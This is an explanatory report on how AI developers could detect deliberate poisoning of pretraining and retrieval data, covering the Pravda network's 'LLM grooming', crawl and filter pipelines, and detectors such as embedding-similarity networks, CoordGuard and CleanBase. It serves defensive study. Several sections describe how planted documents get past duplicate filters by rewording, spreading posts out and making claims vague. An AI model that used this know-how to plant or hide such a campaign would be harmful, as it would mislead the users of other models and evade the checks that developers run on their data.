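# How an AI Lab Could Tell Whether Its Pretraining Data Was Deliberately Targeted

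## What deliberate targeting is and what it can be mistaken for

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word in a pretraining corpus, which is trillions of words of text, mostly from public web pages. Only afterwards does the developer teach it to hold a conversation. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can in principle put text where a developer's crawler will collect it. A government may want to do this so that models describe a war its way, and a company may want to do it so that they recommend its product.

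Deliberate targeting means that one actor, or several working together, planted documents to change what models say. Such a set of documents is a campaign. A lab that suspects a campaign will have trouble proving it, because copied, repetitive and false text was common on the web long before anyone wrote for language models. Web noise is spam, errors, copied news, marketing and machine-written text that nobody planted to influence a model, and much of it looks like a campaign.

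### From a web page to a trained model

Before a model can learn from an article on a small news site, a crawler has to fetch it. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that releases roughly monthly snapshots. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) puts each snapshot at two to three billion addresses. The crawler chooses them based partly on a page budget for each host and partly on harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. A snapshot may include only a handful of pages from an obscure site, or none, and no later step can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

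Next, a program has to find the article's text inside the page's code and drop the menus and boilerplate. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so if a page assembles its text in the visitor's browser, the archived copy lacks that text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found this in pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media content. Extraction also tends to lose metadata such as the publication date. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), four widely used pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) do not extract such metadata. The crawl date may survive, but it is a poor substitute if a lab later wants to know whether a hundred articles came out in the same week.

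Filtering and the removal of duplicates follow, and they discard most of what is left. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the counts for its web data:

| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language | 38.8 |
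| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After trimming of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

Between the last two rows, the developers used classifiers to sort the documents by topic and quality, and drew more heavily on the better ones. About one in eighty of the documents in the first row remained in the last.

The removal of duplicates matters most to an investigator, because the number of copies and where they appeared would reveal a campaign. The Olmo developers kept only the most recent copy from each cluster of near-copies, so they discarded the earliest, which might point to the original publisher. A pipeline can remove duplicates and still keep this information. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts but kept the addresses,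 timestamps and capture counts for every one.

None of these filters is designed to detect manipulation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planted reader comments inside archived pages and followed them through the filters used for Olmo 3's corpus. It estimates the chance of inclusion by multiplying the probabilities that a page takes comments (0.034), that extraction preserves the comment (0.719), and that the page then passes every filter (0.055). The result is about 0.13% of pages, which is small, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus. Comments already on those pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the planted ones. The difference was not significant, so the filters treated planted text much as they treat ordinary text. This was a simulation with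 a single public pipeline, and the private crawlers and filters of the large labs may behave differently.

If the article gets through, the model trains on it, usually alongside billions of others, and its text slightly changes the model's weights. After that, the model has no entry for the article that an engineer could look up or delete.

### Poisoning and retrieval

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" for tampered data and others for a tampered training procedure. They reserve "data poisoning" for cases where the victim trains on tampered data using its own, unaltered procedure, as happens when a lab trains on poisoned text from the open web. Most of the attacks they review rely on a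 trigger, a word or pattern that sets off the unwanted behaviour. Propaganda needs no trigger, because its purpose is to shift the model's usual answers to ordinary questions.

The few confirmed cases of deliberate targeting outside the laboratory are old. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems learned continuously from new input, so attacks could take effect quickly. With pretraining data, someone who posts a page today may wait many months before any model trained on it appears.

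Poisoning is deliberate by definition, so a false article that drifts into a corpus by accident isn't poisoning, even though it can do the same damage as a planted one. When a model repeats a falsehood, that is evidence that the falsehood reached it, but little evidence of whether someone planted it.

A chatbot's answer may not even be evidence about its training, because many chatbots search the web when they answer, and a page retrieved this way can shape the answer without ever having been in a training corpus. NIST distinguishes attacks that require control of training data from attacks that require control of an outside resource the model reads while it runs. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos calls planting false material for chatbots to retrieve "RAG poisoning" (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, or answering with the help of a search). Chatbots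 are most exposed in a data void, a topic on which little reliable text exists. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes chatbots falling back on Kremlin-aligned sites where mainstream outlets had published nothing.

An operator can block a domain from retrieval in an afternoon, but DFRLab sees no remedy for text absorbed in training except an expensive retraining. Retrieval also tends to leave search logs and citations, which are more direct evidence than anything training leaves. Most chatbot audits measure retrieval, not training. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) attributes the differences it found mainly to retrieval.

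### The Pravda network

The most discussed case in this debate is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government agency that counters foreign information operations, described it as part of a larger set of sites that it named Portal Kombat. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains, aimed at countries, language groups, NATO and individual heads of state. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

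The sites publish no original articles. Software copies items from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from Telegram channels, translates them and posts them, often on many sites at once. The translation can be crude. For example, a Chinese-language article on the Taiwan site spelled BRICS as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian abbreviation.

The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten sites over 48 hours each, then scaled up the average of 213 per site to the whole network for a year. One site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, so the average is shaky. The sample also missed the busiest sites, including one for American readers that posted 3,474 articles in two days, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The Project considers its figure an underestimate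 and claimed only "at least 3 million" in its announcement. It seems safe to say that the network publishes millions of articles a year, but not to be more exact. Volume may not be the main concern anyway, since 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model in experiments.

The Project's researchers were struck by how badly the sites served people. The sites had no search function, and their scrolling often failed. The American site drew 955 visits in December 2024, and the median Telegram channel attached to the network had eight subscribers. Because the network put so much effort into duplicating content and so little into serving readers, the researchers reasoned that it was probably publishing for search-engine crawlers and the scrapers that gather text for training. They called this "LLM grooming".

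The inference is reasonable, but the same report gives reasons to doubt it. It suggests two other motives that could operate alongside grooming. One is saturation, so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors keep running into the material. The other is to exploit the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim after meeting it several times, which is stronger when the claim seems to come from several sources. The report also relies on timing. It dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, but a footnote gives the founding as early 2022. If the earlier date is right, the operators adopted the aim of influencing chatbots later, if at all.

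The claim became less precise as it was repeated. Meduza's article is titled *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

### Three questions that need different evidence

"Was our data targeted?" is really three questions. Were the documents coordinated? Were they aimed at models? Who was behind them?

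To detect coordination, a lab looks for sources whose wording, claims, timing or hosting agree more closely than those of independent sources would. Evidence of the sources' aim is either a design choice that makes sense only for a machine reader or a statement of purpose by the people responsible. Sponsorship concerns who paid for or directed the work, and the useful records are contracts, payments, registrations and internal messages.

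Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Newspapers that print the same agency report are coordinated but aren't trying to influence any model. A lone blogger who invents a fact to see whether chatbots will repeat it is trying to influence models without coordinating with anyone. In Pravda's case, coordination is easy to establish because the sites share a parent domain and post identical articles. The aim of influencing models is inferred from the sites' poor design and low traffic. Pro-Russian content does not by itself identify who funds the sites.

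In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under American, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents set out plans for imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages directed at Germany, with the answers of search engines and chatbots among the stated targets. Such documents provide evidence about both a campaign's aim and its sponsor. But because they are plans, they do not establish that any page reached a training corpus, which a lab could check.

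### The rival explanations

Seven ordinary explanations compete with a campaign: spam, search-engine marketing, news syndication, machine-written filler, activism, commercial promotion, and state propaganda meant for human readers.

Spam and search-engine marketing produce clusters of near-identical pages under one owner, built for crawlers, so they are hard to distinguish from deliberate targeting by their design alone. The American Sunlight Project counts Pravda's search optimisation as evidence of grooming, but marketers also optimise for search, and a young industry now sells companies better placement in chatbots' answers. The Project distinguishes that industry from grooming by malign intent, which a lab cannot determine from a page alone. Commercial promotion can also reach a model without any attempt to influence chatbots. DFRLab got Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, to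 recite a company's phone number and web address from promotional announcements, and it seems unlikely that anyone published those details to groom a model.

Syndication causes a lot of repetition. In the Olmo 3 data, exact copies made up 67% of the documents that had passed the first filters, though repeated crawls of the same page explain part of that. Political material spreads through syndication too. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) searched for RT articles from within the EU and found more than 3,019 links, on 316 domains, to identical or nearly identical text. Some of those who reposted the articles were plainly getting around the restrictions on RT, but others may run sites that copy whatever is free, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

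Machine-written filler is harder to tell apart from a disguised campaign than copied text is. A program that rewrites or translates the news to fill a page with advertising produces many versions of one story in different words, and a disguised campaign would look much the same. Such filler is common. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of the 300 most frequent domains for each language in its data found low-quality machine translation, among other things. Finding one message in many styles is therefore weaker evidence of a disguised campaign than it first seems.

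Activists share talking points, post in the same week and mean what they write. Their documents are coordinated by any measure a detector could use, but most are written for other people rather than to influence a model.

State propaganda written for human readers is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it can have the same content, falsehoods and even sponsor as a targeted campaign. Only evidence that someone meant to influence models can distinguish the two. RT, for example, publishes for people, but a model trained on its articles may absorb their claims whether or not anyone in Moscow was thinking of language models.

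### What a lab has and what it lacks

Outside auditors lack direct access to a model's training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl and found tens of thousands of Pravda pages, but this does not prove that any particular model was trained on them. To test what a model had absorbed, DFRLab's researchers needed a large model that Meta had released without conversational training. The training data for the one they chose ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

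A lab can search its own pretraining corpus. It may also have crawl logs, which record when and from where its crawler fetched each page, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints let the lab compare the model's behaviour before and after training on a given batch of text. The lab also knows what it filtered out. When the Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, it blocked domains on official lists of banned propaganda outlets, then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and dropped those concerned with geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. This precaution must also have removed honest writing about the war. But Bergmanis and colleagues can say which documents they removed and why, which an outsider with only the finished model could not.

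Some labs are less well placed. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model meant to be fully auditable, took its web text from corpora that other groups had already filtered, and did no further deduplication. If one of those groups had discarded forty copies of a suspicious article, the lab would have to look for evidence of them in that group's records, if the group kept any.

Labs generally lack the evidence that ties a website to a person, such as domain registrars' customer files, hosting and payment records, intercepted messages, and accounts from defectors. Public registration records are of limited help. The Pravda operators, for example, moved most of their sites to subdomains of a single domain, so a lookup returns the same parent record for each of those sites, and a lab has to get each one's creation date from web archives or continuous monitoring.

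Researchers disagree about which of these materials to rely on most. Some think coordination shows in the text itself, because a lab can find shared claims and framing by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), even when no two documents share a sentence. Others put more trust in provenance, the record of each document's source, collection date and processing. A third group starts from the trained model and uses training-data attribution, methods for estimating which documents caused a given behaviour. Sceptics expect most of the alarming clusters to turn out to be syndication, marketing or ordinary propaganda, which chatbots repeat mainly because nobody has published anything better on the subject.

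## The view that coordination shows in the text even when the wording varies

Language models have made it very easy for the people behind a campaign to vary the vocabulary, language, length and supposed author of every document they plant. The claim is harder to vary, because documents that don't push the same claim, or at least the same slant, won't move a model in any particular direction. On this view, a lab should compare what documents mean rather than how they are worded.

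Variation also seems to weaken a campaign. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied documents planted in the databases that chatbots search. Attackers give documents about the same question similar meanings because this makes the attack more likely to work. When the researchers simulated attackers who used fewer or less similar documents, some largely escaped detection, but their attacks also succeeded less often. If that holds generally, campaigns that are harder to find are also less effective.

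### Similarity networks

Most of the methods come from research on social media, where investigators look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta uses this term when several accounts work together to deceive people and fake accounts are central to the operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from coordinated behaviour, which is exceptional similarity between users, genuine or not. Detectors measure only the similarity, which can also arise without a plan, for example when a meme spreads.

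Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method. They assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. An investigator then works through five steps:

1. Guess how a campaign would behave and pick a trace that would reveal it, such as links, images, hashtags or posting times. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
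2. Connect each account to the traces it used, and give common traces less weight. Many accounts mention the same celebrity, so a shared mention means little.
3. Score every pair of accounts by how similar their traces are.
4. Discard the weaker links, often all but the top 1% or 0.5%.
5. Treat each group of accounts that remain connected as a suspect cluster, and read what they posted.

In one case study, researchers compared images that Twitter accounts posted about the Hong Kong protests. They reduced each image to a summary of its colours, so that cropped or brightened versions would often still match, and kept only the strongest 1% of links between accounts. This left three clusters totalling 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them.

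Pacheco and colleagues already expected campaigners to paraphrase their posts with language models but keep the same hashtags, so they looked for accounts that used identical sequences of at least five hashtags in a day. The largest group they found on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that promoted stricter gun control. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but this looks more like activism than deception. They also warn that similar content alone is not evidence of coordination, because strangers who use the share buttons on news websites post identical messages.

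The percentile cut-off in the fourth step is a problem for a lab because it always produces suspects. Any collection of accounts has a top 1%, even one with no campaign in it. Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the data to see how many strong links would arise by chance, but leave this to future work. Shuffling would be harder to get right for news articles, because the shuffled data would still have to reflect that everyone writes about the same event on the same day.

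Other researchers have used different traces and weighted them differently. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes tools that connect accounts that post the same text, similar text or the same link, or that reply to the same post. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, adapt a formula from research on co-authorship. A trace shared by *n* accounts adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the tie between each pair of them, so a link that only two accounts posted adds 1, while a link that 101 accounts posted adds 0.01. They also give less weight to actions further apart in time.

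### A test with planted campaigns

A campaigner can reword texts so that none are identical, drop shared links and stagger the posting times, but the texts will still have similar meanings. A detector can compare meanings by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This is higher when the embeddings point in more similar directions and reaches 1 when the directions match. Some embedding models handle several languages, so a text and its translation get similar embeddings.

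*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tests this idea most directly. On real platforms, almost nobody knows for certain which accounts are coordinated, so researchers can't check a detector's results. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore planted their own campaigns in a copy of 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. Each campaign usually consisted of ten invented channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, and usually four more that pushed a fictional story, such as one about a made-up relief group diverting aid convoys.

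The researchers compared five detectors. Three used older signals: the same text within an hour, the same link within an hour, and posts in the same two-minute slots more often than the channels' activity would predict. The other two looked for posts within six hours of each other that had similar words or similar embeddings. For each pair of channels, the researchers divided the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' total post counts. A channel's score was the sum of its five highest pair values. Without the division, large news channels scored highest, because they cover the same events and so publish many similar posts.

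The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for some of their 20 set-ups, averaged over three versions of each campaign. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of the embedding detector's top-ranked channels that belonged to the campaign, counting only as many channels as were planted.

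| Campaign | Same text | Same link | Same time | Similar words | Similar meaning | True hits at the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copied, spread over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
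| Reworded, spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, spread out, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Half Russian, half English, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Each in its own voice, spread out, during the June war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 87% |
| Each in its own voice, spread out, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 90% |
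| Reworded, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Each in its own voice, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Each older detector caught the behaviour it was built for and little else. The embedding detector found every campaign that published four planted posts a day, including those in two languages, which is strong evidence for the view when campaigns post that often.

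The method does much worse with quiet campaigns. When each channel published one planted post a day and the claim was vague, an analyst who read the ten highest-ranked channels would have found at most one campaign channel, even though the AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87.

A rough calculation shows how much the score depends on the share of posts that are planted. Suppose each planted post matches one post from each partner channel and nothing else matches. If a loud channel publishes 14 posts a day and four are planted, its tie to each partner is 4/14, or 0.29, and five ties add up to 1.43. If a quiet channel publishes 11 posts and one is planted, five ties add up to only 0.45. Among the real channels that the researchers measured over a week in July, the median score was 0.14 and one in ten scored above 0.44. The quiet campaign would therefore fall among the most repetitive tenth of ordinary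 channels. With 195 real channels, that tenth contains about twice as many channels as the campaign.

Lowering the threshold catches more coordinated channels but also flags more ordinary ones. To catch 80% of the quiet campaign in which each channel kept its own voice, the embedding detector also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or roughly 32 false alarms for eight hits. The false alarms were uneven across political perspectives. The detector flagged 30% of the channels offering "alternative geopolitics", 29% of the aggregators of open-source intelligence and 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, but 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. By contrast, during the June war the word-overlap detector flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

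Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the explanation seems sound: the detectors wrongly flag a channel as part of a campaign when it relays the same agencies as its neighbours or repeats the same state line. A lab that deleted everything such a detector flagged could unintentionally remove much of one political community's writing from its corpus.

In some respects, the planted campaigns were also easier to find than real ones might be. The invented channels had only two weeks of history, and their operators did not adapt to the detectors. Ten planted channels among about 200 is also a far higher proportion than a lab should expect in web data.

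### A machine-written background

In another experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the background by having Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available language model, imitate 100 of the channels, using examples of each channel's real posts. The simulated channels reacted to one another and to real posts from 20 official and state-affiliated outlets.

Every detector failed in this simulation. The embedding detector had found a reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC fell to 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs of the simulation. To catch 80% of the planted channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. One cause was that the planted channels published more cover posts, about 45 a day instead of ten. The larger cause was that the simulation's ordinary channels already resembled a campaign. Their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 in the real data, which made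 them about 40 times more homogeneous.

The web is probably less uniform than the simulated channels, which all used one model and drew on much the same news. Its machine-written filler comes from many models, prompts and source articles. Even a weaker effect would be a concern, though, because the method depends on ordinary writers differing from one another. A lab that set its threshold on pages from before 2022 should expect more false alarms on recent ones.

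The text alone doesn't separate a campaign's members from the people who believed it. When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the planted posts, some restated the story in their own posts, and the embedding detector flagged many of these channels too. In each run of the reworded campaign, 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels it flagged had picked up the story this way.

### What duplicate checks miss

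Labs already remove near-copies from their corpora and might hope to catch a campaign at that stage. Lee and Kim (2026) tested this in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, using groups of six passages that all support the same false answer to a question. "Polymorphic" means that the passages take different forms, and a "sybil" is one of several fake identities controlled by one person.

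Their simplest filter divides the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number of distinct words in both together. With a cut-off of 0.60, it caught all the groups made of copies and none of the reworded groups, whose average overlap was 0.27. Embeddings did better, but no cut-off caught nearly all the reworded groups while leaving honest text alone:

| Minimum cosine similarity | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
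| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 1.8% false-positive rate in the middle row is too high to be usable. A thousand honest articles about one event make about 500,000 pairs, so that rate would produce about 9,000 false links.

Rewording also made the passages more persuasive. When Lee and Kim showed Qwen2.5-72B six planted passages alongside four ordinary ones, it gave the false answer 4.0% of the time if the planted passages were copies and 22.8% if they were reworded. An attacker therefore has a reason to vary the wording even if nobody is checking for duplicates. The varied wording that gets the passages past a filter may also lead a model to treat them as independent confirmation.

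One-sided writing that contains no falsehoods is harder to catch. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated 588 short documents that each use true statements to argue one side of a public controversy. Two people checked 252 of them and, after review, judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim. The researchers compared the generated documents with 1,478 texts that people had written about the same controversies. None of the generated documents had a near-duplicate, defined as another document in its set with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Six of the human texts did, although two of those were blank entries, so a duplicate filter would have removed more human writing than generated writing.

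The planted texts were slightly more similar to their nearest neighbours than the human texts were, with a median similarity of 0.798 compared with 0.772. The real difference may be a little larger, since the human set had more documents per topic and so more chances of a close match. Length was a clearer sign of coordination. Both sets had a median of 66 words, but the planted documents ranged from 45 to 82 words, while the human ones ranged from 0 to 361. A lab could look for this kind of regularity but can't count on finding it, because the narrow range probably comes from the way the researchers generated the documents, and another generator would leave a different pattern.

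A similarity cut-off of 0.95 caught most of Lee and Kim's reworded groups and none of Yang and colleagues' documents. Some of the gap arises because the two teams used different embedding models, whose scores aren't comparable. The tasks also differed, since Lee and Kim's passages all support one specific answer, whereas Yang and colleagues' documents argue for the same side of a debate through different arguments. The view that coordination shows in the text is stronger for a campaign that repeats a particular claim than for one that promotes a general attitude.

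### Scoring a group of passages

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) presents CoordGuard, a filter that checks the passages a chatbot has just retrieved to answer a question. Planted passages tend to resemble one another and to be highly relevant to the question, so the many filters that look for outliers are poorly suited to catching them. In the paper's tests, CoordGuard removed all the planted text in 73% of attacks, compared with 8% for removing the least relevant passages and 17% for removing the most isolated ones.

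Suppose a chatbot retrieves five passages, and three of them, A, B and C, are planted. The planted passages' cosine similarities to the question are 0.85, 0.84 and 0.80. The two honest passages score 0.80 and 0.78. The similarity between A and B is 0.90, between A and C 0.88, and between B and C 0.86. Every pair that includes an honest passage has a similarity between 0.75 and 0.79.

CoordGuard first multiplies the similarity between two passages by the lower of their similarities to the question. For A and B, this gives a score of 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756. It then measures how far each pair's score is above the median, in units of the typical deviation from that median. With plausible values for the honest pairs, the median is about 0.616 and the typical deviation about 0.023, so A and B score about six units above the median. The other two planted pairs score more than three units above it,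 and no remaining pair reaches one. CoordGuard links two passages when their score is more than one unit above the median, so A, B and C form a group.

The group's score is the product of three numbers:

- the average similarity within the group, here 0.88
- the average similarity to the question, here 0.83
- the natural logarithm of one plus the group's size, here ln 4 = 1.39

The product is about 1.01. Two passages with the same averages would score 0.80, because the logarithm rewards larger groups.

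Three honest articles about the same event could produce these same numbers. Li and colleagues call this benign co-relevance, and it limits how well the score works. Across seven embedding models, the AUC for separating attacked questions from clean ones was between 0.657 and 0.740. Even at 0.740, a clean question outscores an attacked one about a quarter of the time.

Without the CoordGuard filter, the chatbot answered 32.8% of clean questions correctly, and attacks succeeded 57.6% of the time when at least one planted passage was retrieved. When CoordGuard always removed the highest-scoring group, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, but accuracy on clean questions fell to 19.2%, and the filter removed passages for 90% of those questions. A more cautious setting, which acted only on unusually high scores and used a different embedding model, kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks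 succeed. In 80% of the clean questions where accuracy suffered, the removed group contained the only evidence for the right answer.

The argument for this view is that a campaign must repeat its claims. In one stress test, Li and colleagues planted three passages that each gave a different wrong answer. A score that measured agreement should have dropped, but the average rose from 0.950 to 1.056. The passages were still about the same person or event, and the embeddings mostly picked up that shared subject.

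A lab could try to measure more directly what documents claim. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to label documents as for, against or neutral on a given question. It correctly labelled 90.5% of the planted documents, on topics it had not seen in training. In most of its errors, it mistook one side for the other, sometimes because a document supported one option by attacking another. A classifier like this would catch a shared slant that embeddings miss, but the lab has to specify which question to check.

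### Signs of a common writer

If one person or one model wrote all the documents, similarities in style might reveal it, even across different subjects. Stylometry, the study of authorship through habits such as punctuation and the use of common words, can link texts by the same person. It works best with a short list of suspects and long samples of their writing, which a lab searching the open web doesn't have.

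Machine-written text may be easier to recognise. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier on short sequences of characters, and it separated their simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, even though the model had eight real posts to imitate for each simulated channel. Part of the score reflects changes in the news, since real posts from earlier months could also be told apart from later ones, with an AUC of 0.66. Still, the model seems to have kept a recognisable style across the 100 simulated channels.

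The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the model in question, so a lab would have to guess which model a campaign had used. Even a correct guess would identify only the model, and a popular model has many users. Lee and Kim also tried a test that needs no labelled examples, flagging text that GPT-2, a small older model, could easily predict. It caught 99.0% of the reworded groups, but their comparison doesn't include its false-positive rate, and plain human prose is often easy to predict too.

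People can also write campaign material themselves. In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check for automation, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. Machine authorship is weak evidence on its own because so much web noise is machine-written. Traces of the same model across a group of sites that present themselves as unrelated newsrooms would be stronger evidence.

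### From channels and questions to a corpus

CleanBase is the closest of these methods to what a lab would run, because it scans a whole collection and doesn't need a question. It connects each document to its nearest neighbours by embedding, then samples the connections to estimate the average similarity and how much similarity varies. It keeps only the connections with similarity well above average, and flags any set of three or more documents that are all connected to one another. Removing the flagged documents cut one attack's success rate from 97% to 6%.

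Jin and colleagues found that wrongly removing legitimate documents did little harm, because other documents contained the same information. Tolerating false positives is therefore reasonable when cleaning a database, but not when trying to show that a campaign took place. One of their collections has 2.68 million documents, so a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag almost 27,000 of them.

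A pretraining corpus is much larger: Olmo 3's final mix has 3.15 billion documents, over a thousand times as many. A large lab could probably still manage the computation. With 768 numbers per embedding, as in the CleanBase experiments, the whole set would take up about ten terabytes, and approximate search methods avoid comparing every pair. Short insertions are a harder problem, because one embedding per document hides them. A planted reader comment under a long article would barely change the article's embedding, so the lab would have to split documents into passages and compare many more items.

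The harder problems arise because a corpus has no accounts. Websites are an imperfect substitute, since a blogging platform hosts thousands of unrelated writers and one operator can run a hundred sites. The TeleTwin score also depends on what share of a channel's output matches its neighbours, and for a website the lab can only estimate that share from the pages its crawler fetched. Pacheco and colleagues drop accounts with too few posts to compare, but a lab that did the same would drop many obscure sites, where a campaign might well publish. Methods that rely on an account's history are of little use here, because web pages don't contain a sequence of actions to compare. One such method would build on the finding by Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, that accounts in the same campaign change their behaviour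 over time in similar ways.

Reliable dates are often missing too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted only matches published within six hours of each other, which excludes most chance resemblances. Without publication times, a lab would have to compare each article with everything written on the subject, and it would find far more links between documents that are similar only because they cover the same event or copy the same source.

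A lab checking pretraining data has no particular question around which to search for planted documents. This also weakens the argument that a well-hidden campaign must be a weak one. In retrieval, planted documents have to lie close to a particular question or the chatbot won't fetch them, so they also end up close to each other. Training has no retrieval step, so articles about trade, sport and history could all be written to flatter the same government while lying far apart in an embedding. None of these experiments measured whether spreading a message that way makes it less effective in training.

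The most practical option may be for the lab itself to list subjects that someone would plausibly want to influence, gather the passages closest to each, and label the position each passage takes. It could then check whether sites with no apparent connection agree more on these subjects than on comparable ones that nobody has much reason to target. This comparison would account for some of the innocent similarity that a fixed threshold would not. But the method would miss any campaign on a subject the lab hadn't listed.

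## The view that records of origin are the better evidence

Records of where a page came from can connect documents on any subject, including subjects the lab never thought to check. The main argument for relying on them is that a language model can reword an article for almost nothing, while hiding that websites share an origin takes more money and effort. Every website needs a domain, a server and a date on which it first appeared, and anyone who wants fifty websites to look unrelated has to arrange these separately for each one. A single shortcut, such as reusing a server, can connect sites whose articles have nothing in common.

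VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) shows how this works in practice. The agency began with one website aimed at French readers and traced the rest of the Pravda network from it:

1. Four sites for readers in other Western countries had similar names, the same page code and the same IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. Someone had registered four of the five domains on the same day in June 2023.
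2. Another 41 sites, mostly with the names of Ukrainian cities, had the same browser-tab icon as the first five and servers in the same small block of IP addresses. All 41 also had the word "ZOV" in their source code.
3. The IP addresses of the first five sites led to 147 older ones aimed at Russian and Ukrainian towns. Some of their servers sent an identical E-Tag, a label that helps a browser tell whether a file has changed.

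A comparison of texts would have missed many of these 193 sites. The older ones mostly carried local news about sport, festivals and official events, and the site for Belgorod published different articles from the site for Kamchatka. The sites' registration dates were much harder to explain as coincidence. In the second part of its report, VIGINUM found that 25 of the domains were registered on a single day in December 2013, with less than three minutes between registrations, and 30 more within a few minutes in November 2018.

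The dates also help explain why accounts differ on when the network began. The German site's domain dates from February 2023, the first Ukrainian city sites from April 2022 and the oldest local sites from 2013, so each account may be right about a different part of the network.

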